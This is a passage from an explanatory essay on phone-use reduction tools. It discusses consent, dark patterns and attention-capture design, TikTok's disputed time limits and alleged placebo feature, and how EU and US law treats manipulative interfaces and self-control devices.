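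The observers recorded 47 groups on the ordinary evening and 27 on the evening with baskets. The median group spent 75% of the time with nobody using a phone on the ordinary evening, compared with 98.5% on the evening with baskets. The observers saw everyone on their phones at once in ten of the 47 groups without a basket and in none of the groups with one. The median group's longest phone-free spell was 4 minutes 39 seconds with the basket and 3 minutes 30 seconds without, but this difference could easily be chance.

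These results come from comparing one evening with one other, so a livelier crowd could have produced them even if the baskets had no effect. The researchers also observed the median group for only five or six minutes. Cesareo and colleagues can't tell whether the basket or the slogan made the difference, and they advise caution because their estimates are so imprecise.

Cesareo and colleagues didn't ask the customers whether they wanted to use their phones less, because asking would have compromised the study. They suppose that people had come to enjoy each other's company and might have agreed to the aim beforehand. By Jacobs's list, then, the customers had not agreed to the goal, though many may have shared it. The customers could see the method, because the basket stood in the middle of the table, and they could ignore it whenever they liked. They had less say over the observation, because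 they did not know that anyone was counting. The intrusion was small, though, since the researchers collected no personal data, not even age or gender.

The slogan is harder to defend. It suggests that anyone who keeps their phone isn't really sociable, so a parent waiting to hear from a babysitter must put the phone away or look rude. Cesareo and colleagues concede that some customers may have found it mildly paternalistic. They could have asked people about it on the way out, without affecting the behavior they were observing. A pub that wanted to keep the baskets could put them on half the tables and let customers choose where to sit.

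At a private dinner, the other people's wishes matter too. A guest may go along with LockDoll only out of politeness, but friends may reasonably mind if the guest spends the meal using a phone, and they don't need the guest's consent to say so. A friend who asks directly can also find out why the guest needs the phone, which LockDoll can't.

Consent means less at work, where refusing may have consequences. An employer can have good job-related reasons to restrict personal phones during working hours, but signatures from staff who were afraid to refuse add little to them. The employer should at least announce the rule. It also matters who receives information about individuals. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander contrast a "little sister" device, which tells people about themselves, with a "big brother" device, which reports on them to someone else. Their examples are a tap that chides a child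 for wasting water and a restaurant sink that lets the boss know who has washed their hands. An app that shows employees their own phone use becomes a big brother device if it also sends the figures to their manager.

A school that bans phones is coercing its pupils, and their consent can't justify the ban. Jacobs notes that standard ethical analysis almost never permits coercion unless someone is a threat to themselves or others. Phone use rarely poses such a threat, but that standard seems better suited to adults than to 12-year-olds, whom schools already compel to attend. A ban has to be justified by its effect on pupils' learning, including that of the phone user's classmates. Asking pupils how the ban should work may still make it fairer, since they know when they need to reach a parent or check a bus time.

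Parents have the strongest claim to decide for someone else, and with a six-year-old the child's interests matter far more than the child's agreement. That is no longer true by sixteen. A teenager may accept a bedtime limit but refuse to let her parents see which apps she uses, and legal protections for minors won't settle that argument at home. Her parents might let her choose the method and gradually hand over the settings, so that she has some practice before she manages her phone alone. If she rejects every limit, they may still decide to impose one. She can argue with them about a lock they impose openly, but if they give her a robot that sulks when she uses her phone, she may blame herself instead of questioning their decision.

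## Can a tool meant to help be manipulative?

A robot that acts sulky to get a teenager off her phone and an app that keeps her scrolling can influence her in much the same way, through guilt, rewards or the fear of losing something. Researchers have spent years cataloguing the methods apps use to hold people's attention. Some self-control tools look more manipulative than their purpose would suggest when judged by the same catalogue.

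### From dark patterns to attention capture

The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and published a gallery of examples, such as an online shop that slips an extra item into the customer's basket. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five strategies: nagging people, obstructing them, hiding things from them, designing a screen to favour one choice, and forcing them to do one thing to get another.

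By that list alone, self-control tools use many dark patterns. One Sec's pause is obstruction, and MindShift's four messages in a row are nagging. They are excluded only because Gray and colleagues' definition also requires a dark pattern to work against the user's interests. Someone therefore has to decide what those interests are before calling a design dark.

In a review of how researchers define dark patterns, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found that only 22 of the 86 types involved deception. Many are obvious and annoying, such as "confirmshaming", where the button for saying no is labelled with something like "No thanks, I don't like saving money".

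Most of this work covered designs that take people's money or data. Only one of Brignull's original 12 patterns, adverts disguised as other content, was about taking their time. To fill this gap, Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis reviewed 43 papers and described 11 attention-capture designs in *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (2023). They define these as recurring designs that exploit psychological weaknesses to capture attention, often causing users to lose track of their goals and time, feel less in control, and later regret it.

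Four of the 11 designs deceive people, for example with a message made to look as if a friend sent it. The other seven tempt people with something they enjoy at the time. Temptation is harder to judge because people sometimes want to be tempted but almost never want to be deceived. In a study of YouTube users that Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite, participants described recommendations as reducing their control in 77% of cases and supporting it in 23%, depending partly on whether they had come for a particular video or to pass the time. The reviewers therefore advise designers to be careful with these designs but don't want to ban them outright.

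### How four of the designs work

Infinite scroll loads more content whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. This removes a natural stopping point and the effort of asking for more. It also offers a variable reward, because the next post could be a friend's wedding or an advert. In one study, people compared passive scrolling on Twitter to being a zombie.

Pull-to-refresh reloads a feed when the user swipes down. Critics compare it to pulling the lever of a slot machine. The reward varies because the user doesn't know whether a new post will appear after the short animation, or whether it will be any good. Perhaps this is why most papers criticising the design are about social networks and not email.

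With autoplay, the viewer has to act to stop watching. When a video ends, YouTube runs a seven-second countdown and then starts the next one. One viewer described "Just one more" turning into a couple of hours. YouTube has a switch in the video player to turn autoplay off, while social networks often make the setting hard to find.

Streaks rely on people's fear of loss. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and one missed day resets the count to zero. A 200-day streak is therefore harder to give up than a five-day one, even if neither friend has anything to say. The streak is also shared, so someone who wants a day off has to let a friend down. Monge Roffarello and colleagues group streaks with games such as FarmVille, in which crops lose their value if the player doesn't return in time to harvest them.

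Infinite scroll and autoplay mainly make sessions longer, while pull-to-refresh and streaks give people reasons to come back. A tool that targets long sessions will therefore do little about someone's Snapchat streak. The review can't show which design matters most, because it counts the papers that criticise each one rather than the minutes each adds.

### Making the designs visible

If these designs work partly because people don't notice them, pointing them out might help. Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Nudging Users Towards Conscious Social Media Use*, tested this with an Android app for Instagram, TikTok and Facebook. Six phone users helped develop it by sketching ideas on paper. While someone scrolls, a small speedometer floats over the feed and shows a higher speed the more they scroll. A refresh icon turns red if they keep reloading the page. Tapping either one brings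 up a message, from a simple reminder to advice to take a break.

Seventeen people, 14 of them men and most students, used the app for two weeks. Their daily minutes on the three networks did not change significantly. As the days passed, they refreshed less often at the level the app counted as excessive and did more of their scrolling at normal intensity. Their average score on a smartphone addiction questionnaire fell from 31.7 to 29.2, and the number of people above the threshold for addiction fell from seven to four.

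Monge Roffarello and De Russis say that the study was exploratory and needs a control group. It also had no period without the widgets, so refreshes might have fallen because people got used to a new app, or because they enjoyed refreshing to see the icon change at first and then did it less. All the participants wanted better phone habits and knew what the researchers were testing, which could account for a 2.5-point improvement on a questionnaire. People may have spent just as long on social media but felt more in charge of it, which would be a success for someone bothered by feeling out of control rather than by the time spent.

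### Goals that users don't share

James Williams, a former Google strategist who went on to study philosophy at Oxford, thinks the trouble with such products is their purpose. In his 2018 book *Stand Out of Our Light*, he compares them to a faulty satnav. Drivers would stop trusting a satnav that kept taking them somewhere they had not asked to go, but people keep using products that do the same to their attention. Companies aim for more time on the site and more clicks, while hardly anybody wants to spend as long as possible on social media. Williams thinks that, besides wasting hours, distraction can keep people from living by their longer-term aims, or from working out what those aims are.

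One can reply that people can benefit from a company's product without sharing the company's goal, as customers do when they buy breakfast from a baker who wants to sell bread. People also seem to want much of their phone use. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, which leaves more than two thirds that those problems don't explain. In Zheng and Choe's study, people who wanted to cut down still leaned towards continuing, or had no preference, in most of their answers.

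But a company that measures only time can't distinguish the hours users value from those they regret, and it earns money from both. A baker doesn't have this problem, because few people buy bread against their better judgement. Williams's criticism therefore seems right about the roughly one third and too broad about the rest.

Companies that sell self-control tools can also have interests that conflict with their users'. Users share the purpose of an app for staying off Instagram, but the company also needs them to keep paying, and it loses a subscription when a customer breaks the habit for good.

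### The same test for the helpers

Several methods appear on both sides:

| Method | In a product that wants attention | In a self-control tool |
|---|---|---|
| Something withers | FarmVille crops lose value if the player stays away | Forest's tree dies if the user gives in to the phone |
| A streak | Snapchat counts days of exchanged pictures | An app counts days under a limit |
| Shame about saying no | A button that makes refusing sound foolish | FocusBuddy's Skip button, which makes the cat sad |
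| A lovable character | Cute animals in a game | A robot or pet that droops when its owner picks up the phone |
| A difficult exit | A Facebook account that takes many steps to delete | A subscription that is hard to cancel |

Forest's tree relies on mild guilt. The user plants it knowing the rule and can lose only a picture. Keeping the tree alive means leaving the phone alone, the opposite of what FarmVille requires. Guilt becomes more of a problem when it outlasts the session or attaches to a character such as the FocusBuddy cat.

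A self-control streak encourages people to keep doing something they chose, but, like other rewards, it can replace the goal. Someone on day 90 might avoid looking up a train on their phone just to keep the streak. Once it breaks, they may see little point in limiting their phone use for the rest of the day. An app could soften this by counting good days in the month, so that someone who has one bad evening loses one day instead of ninety.

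Lacey and Caudwell, two researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, argue that cuteness in home robots is a dark pattern because it makes a robot seem vulnerable and in need of protection, so people forget how much personal data it can access. The legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar point in a 2026 newspaper article, which Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises. His underlying objection to technology in the home, cute or not, is that "someone else designed and controls it". In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2025) are concerned about robots that use emotional bonds to exploit vulnerable people, for example in elder care and children's education.

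These are mostly warnings about what could happen. *When It's Cute but also Dark* (Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham, 2024) analyses a single game, FarmVille 3, and suggests only that cuteness may be an effective dark pattern. Cuteness also seems harmless when there is nothing for it to hide. Palmo's two simple sensors reveal very little about its owner, but LockDoll's app monitors the phones of everyone who links to it. Lacey and Caudwell's argument has some force here, because a guest who would hesitate to install monitoring software at a friend's house might do it for a waving cat.

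An alarming statistic can mislead even when its numbers are correct. Suppose an app tells a new user that four hours a day on the phone will take up ten years of their life. The sum is correct for 60 years of use (4 ÷ 24 × 60), but it counts maps, calls to family and films on the train as lost time. Zheng and Choe's participants leaned towards stopping in about 28% of their answers. If the user would rather have stopped for the same share of their phone time, the figure would be under three years. That is only a rough guess, but it is closer to what the user might regret. A frightening total also helps sell subscriptions, and it could leave people feeling less in control than before if the experiment on describing Instagram use as an addiction is right.

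A tool's good purpose does least to justify manipulative design in subscriptions and data collection. According to Monge Roffarello and colleagues, people who wanted to leave Facebook had to find a tab inside another tab, choose between deactivating and deleting, enter a password, give a reason and get past a suggestion that they just log out. A self-control app that made cancelling this hard would make money from the difficulty without helping its customers. The same is true of collecting usage records that the tool doesn't need. An app that locks Instagram at ten doesn't need a list of everything else its user opens, although that list would interest an advertiser.

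### Do good aims excuse the methods?

One answer is that good aims excuse these techniques, provided the aims are the user's own. Attention-capture designs exploit a passing impulse against what people want in the longer run, whereas Forest uses the impulse to protect a virtual tree to help them do what they want in the longer run. On this view, Forest is not a dark pattern. Defenders can add that platforms have far larger budgets and more data, and that a self-control app without streaks or characters might be too dull for anyone to keep.

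The other answer is that a tool's methods matter as well as its aims. Guilt is unpleasant even when it serves a good cause. Any company that uses streaks or mascots, including those that sell language lessons, can also say that these features are for the user's benefit, and perhaps most of them believe it.

Consent resolves much of the concern about manipulation when adults choose a method, understand it and can switch it off. It doesn't cover misleading statistics, hidden cancel buttons or unnecessary data collection, because people don't choose a tool for those, and the tool would work as well without them.

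That leaves guilt, streaks and characters that people chose but have come to dislike. The reviewers' criteria for attention-capture designs are a useful check on these tools too. If people lose sight of why they installed a tool, feel controlled by it or regret the time they spend on it, the designer has built something close to what the tool was meant to fight. A company could ask users about these problems after three months, as well as counting how many still use the tool.

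### Time limits from the platforms themselves

Platforms also offer tools for using them less, but their motives are harder to trust. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which they can bypass or turn off. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024 and accidentally revealed parts of its complaint that quoted internal documents. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes the documents.

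According to the complaint, TikTok judged the limit by three measures, and reducing teenagers' time on the app wasn't one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". An executive approved the feature on the condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's "core metrics". In a test, the prompts cut teenagers' average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107, which was still 47 minutes above the limit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the option to set limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, although the participants were adults who had joined a study.

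Kentucky alleges that TikTok designed its time limit to be ineffective. Its evidence includes TikTok's plan to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, which looks like a cap on how well the limit could work. However, the filing, as Louisville Public Media (2024) quotes it, also states that use fell by much less than TikTok had expected and "approved as acceptable". TikTok may therefore have been willing to accept a larger drop. This weakens the claim that it built the limit to fail, but makes it harder to explain why, as Kentucky alleges, TikTok did nothing when it learned that the limit barely worked.

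A TikTok spokesperson said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". The company said it stood by its safeguards, including default screen-time limits and a feature that links parents' accounts to their children's. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that parents can set limits from 40 minutes to two hours. The complaint quotes only parts of the company's files, and the full documents might look better. TikTok could also argue that a limit teenagers can dismiss respects their freedom, and that a hard lock would annoy them or send them to another app.

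That would be a reasonable defence if TikTok had announced a reminder, but it announced a limit. A parent who reads that the app limits teenagers to an hour may decide not to set a limit at home. If public trust was the main measure of success, the feature was meant to influence parents and journalists as much as teenagers. According to the complaint, the same documents show that an executive called videos urging users to take a break "useful" talking points but "not altogether effective".

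Regulators have reached a similar view of the tools. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says the time limits are easy to dismiss and add little friction. The Commission also doubts that parental controls work well, because parents need time and skill to set them up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless". The findings are preliminary, but they fit the 1.5-minute result.

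New York has since made a more serious allegation. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports on parts of the state's lawsuit that a judge unsealed in October. They concern Algo Refresh, a feature that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who turned it on, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared them with people who had the working version to see how long each group stayed and how ad revenue changed. A product manager objected internally that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

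TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. Nobody can measure what a tool does without a comparison group. New York also objects to another test, in which TikTok withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that the company denies such tests make the platform less safe.

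Holding back a new feature at least doesn't mislead people into thinking they have it. The placebo test, if it happened as New York describes, deceived people who wanted help into believing they had found it. A good aim doesn't seem to excuse this, because TikTok could have got the same information from volunteers who knew that some of them would receive a version that did nothing, as in drug trials.

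## Where does the law draw the line?

TikTok's alleged placebo test would probably have broken European law if the company had run it on people in the European Union, because a reset button that does nothing deceives whoever presses it. The rules are less clear about designs that people can see but find hard to resist, such as autoplay. A law the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 would cover some of these designs. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules for products that take more time or money than people meant to give, and the rules are rather poorly suited to a robot that gets people off their phones.

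### Deceptive interfaces on platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's preamble extends this to designs that have this effect unintentionally. A platform that lets an algorithm pick whichever screen holds people longest therefore can't excuse itself by saying that no human chose the design. Philosophers of manipulation find such cases difficult. Article 25's examples include making one answer more prominent than the others, asking again after the user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

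Article 25 is narrower than its wording suggests. It covers only online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and show it to the public, and it exempts small companies. It also doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive, from 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices by any business if they are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Regulators have to show this likely effect case by case, except for a short list of practices that are always banned. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design but hasn't stopped it from spreading. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns for stricter rules.

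In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for deceiving users in breach of Article 25, because anyone could buy the blue tick that they took as a sign of a verified account. Autoplay does not deceive users, so a case against it under Article 25 would have to rest on manipulation or distortion, which are harder to prove.

### The case against TikTok

In its TikTok case, the Commission relied on another requirement of the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to mental well-being. In February 2026, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often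 people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

Under this route, the Commission has to show only that TikTok didn't deal properly with a risk it should have seen, not that it manipulated any particular person. But the process is slow, and preliminary findings don't settle a case. TikTok rejects the findings and can reply and offer changes. Only a final decision can bring a fine, which can be up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In early November, the Commission criticised TikTok's recommendation system as harmful (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

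An earlier TikTok case went faster. TikTok quickly withdrew a programme that paid users for screen time after the Commission opened an investigation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*. The article argues that companies comply more readily with clear prohibitions than with rules that depend on whether the harm in each case was "significant" enough.

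### What the AI Act counts as manipulation

The EU's AI Act does depend on significant harm. Its Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
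3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban applies even when the AI uses no hidden technique, but the harm must meet the same threshold.

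The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They don't bind courts, but they contain the fullest official account of how persuasion differs from manipulation. The Commission says persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, as long as the system is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Manipulation mostly works covertly, often through biases or psychological weaknesses, and leads people to make decisions they would not have made if they had understood the influence. The Commission also considers who benefits, because manipulators tend to gain at their target's expense.

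The Commission's account is close to that of Susser and colleagues, in which manipulation is hidden. Both have difficulty accounting for open guilt-tripping, though the Commission allows for some open manipulation by describing it as covert only "in most cases".

The guidelines include an example very close to a phone tool, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. Users may feel stressed and uncomfortable as they quit, but the Commission doesn't count this as significant harm, because it is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, an AI that secretly steered people off Instagram would almost certainly be lawful under Article 5. Renzo would say it still wrongs them. That is compatible with the AI Act, which bans only manipulation that does serious damage and leaves the rest to other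 laws.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would be one of those other laws, replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the member states must now discuss the proposal, so the text may change a good deal. Its rules would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

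Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any business to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it closes a gap in the earlier law by covering every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. The article would also protect consumers' time as well as their money. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which confirms how regulators had come to read the old directive.

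The proposal also lists ten patterns that would always be illegal, so regulators would not have to prove their effect. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also mentions false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

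Autoplay and infinite scroll are treated less strictly. Article 17 mainly requires companies to let users turn such features off. It covers features that designers intend to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee doing so, and names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

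### On or off by default

The Commission considered going further by making companies turn such features off by default. It rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, also argued that many adults like these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. She wants the switch to be "very visible", Ströbele Romero reports.

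Domínguez de Olazábal answers that enjoying a service is weak evidence that people want a company to keep testing how to hold them online for longer than they intended. She adds that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in. Those people chose to respond and already wanted action, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion. Virkkunen's example also has a weakness. Under an opt-in rule, someone learning Spanish could still turn streaks on with a tap, so the example supports keeping the feature available but not having it on by default.

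Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that the switch will become another "stupid cookie banner", with users going through a list of features whenever they open a site. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to opt-in. Cookie banners exist because websites need permission first, and a company that had to ask before turning autoplay on would have an incentive to keep asking. The ban on nagging might prevent that if regulators enforced it.

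The trials suggest that defaults matter. Voluntary limits helped the adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but most people who watch a second video they didn't want will never look for the setting that would prevent it. If the McGill researchers are right that one-off changes are easier to keep, leaving a feature off until someone turns it on should do more than a reminder that TikTok users can dismiss every day.

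The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the opposite criticism. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category" because social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and argues that a test of "excessive" use could also cover books and television. ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but a consumer law doesn't need one, because people can regret the hours they spend on an app without being ill. The objection to "excessive" is more serious, since companies can't tell whether they comply with a law that doesn't define the term. If the test were whether users stay longer than they meant to, regulators would at least have something to measure.

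It is also unclear whether offering the switch protects a company legally. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some of these features might be unlawful manipulation under Article 10 even with an opt-out, and she wants lawmakers to clarify this so that companies can't use the switch as a defence. The answer may depend on the user's state as well as on the design. The proposal would extend the protection of vulnerable consumers to people in a "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which seems to mean something like bereavement or debt and probably wouldn't cover a viewer who is tired at midnight.

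The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban for minors the features that adults would only get the option to switch off. EDRi objects that if a practice harms everyone, the law should ban it for everyone, and that rules for minors alone will bring age checks to more of the internet.

### Verdicts and state laws in the United States

American law has developed partly through jury verdicts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn users of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had used both platforms since childhood and blamed them for harm to her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, plus punitive damages. Both companies said they disagreed with the verdict. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

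The case focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It was a test case for many similar claims, but another jury may decide differently. A verdict makes a feature more expensive to keep if other plaintiffs also win, but it doesn't forbid the feature. A European regulator can order a company to change it for everyone.

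State legislatures have focused on minors and their parents. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that stop platforms from showing minors feeds built from their personal data unless a parent agrees. Both laws also restrict notifications at night. Virginia followed in 2025 with a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, which parents can change. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has challenged several such laws as violations of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand at an early stage of one of these cases. European lawmakers don't face free-speech challenges in the same form.

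Adults get less legal protection. California's privacy law treats consent as invalid if a company obtained it through a dark pattern, which it defines as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. This rule protects people's data but not their time. No state law gives adults an off switch like the one in Article 17.

### A robot that wants the phone put down

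In November 2025, the European Parliament listed "persuasive technologies" that it wanted the Digital Fairness Act to address, including targeted advertising, loot boxes, addictive design and dark patterns, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Neither Fogg's heart-rate monitor nor One Sec would fit on that list. The table shows which parts of the European rules still apply to a tool that discourages phone use.

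| Rule | Status | Does it reach such a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Only if a platform runs it, as with TikTok's time limit |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | AI tools such as Time2Stop, if significant harm is likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Yes, if a business sells it to consumers |
| Data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Yes, if a company collects personal data through it |
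| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 and the banned list | Proposed | Yes, if the seller uses an online interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Only features that encourage compulsive or excessive use |

Most of these rules don't cover Palmo, the desk robot that collapses when a student takes the phone. It follows a fixed response to two sensors, so it is probably not an AI system under the AI Act, and it has no online interface. A company that sold it would have to advertise it honestly, but consumer law doesn't apply to parents who put it on a teenager's desk, because they aren't traders. Consumer law also doesn't cover an employer who secretly slows down social media for staff, because the employer isn't selling them anything. That case would fall under employment and data protection law. The AI Act would apply if a robot or program used a camera to infer from people's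 faces whether they were bored, because it bans AI that reads emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The law sets a few more requirements for tools that talk. The AI Act requires that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. California goes further with companion chatbots, which must remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A phone robot with a personality like that of Alan, the chatbot in StayFocused, might also have to give teenagers these reminders.

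Existing consumer rules apply quite well to sellers of self-control apps. The 2005 directive counts a claim as misleading if its presentation deceives people "even if the information is factually correct", which could cover the figure of ten years lost to the phone. Data protection law requires a company to collect no more data than it needs and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The Digital Fairness Act would also require companies to let customers cancel a subscription online in a few clicks and to get their active agreement before a free trial becomes a paid plan.

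Article 17 fits less well. If an app counts the days its user has stayed under a limit, the seller may have to offer a way to turn the streak off, but only if the streak could foreseeably lead to compulsive use of the app. The article would not help FocusBuddy users who wanted to silence the cat's moods, because the cat's sadness is meant to get them to take a break. The right to an off switch would depend on what the guilt encourages users to do.

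The list of banned patterns could have the opposite problem and ban obstacles that people asked for. Out of context, Time2Stop's typing task looks like a deliberately complicated way to refuse, and MindShift's series of messages looks like repeated pressure to reverse a decision. The makers could answer that the user had already decided to cut down and that the obstacle protects this decision. But any practice on the list would be unfair in all circumstances, so this defence might fail unless lawmakers limit the entries to pressure that serves the seller. Parliament and the member states could exempt obstacles that people set up for themselves and can remove by the next morning.
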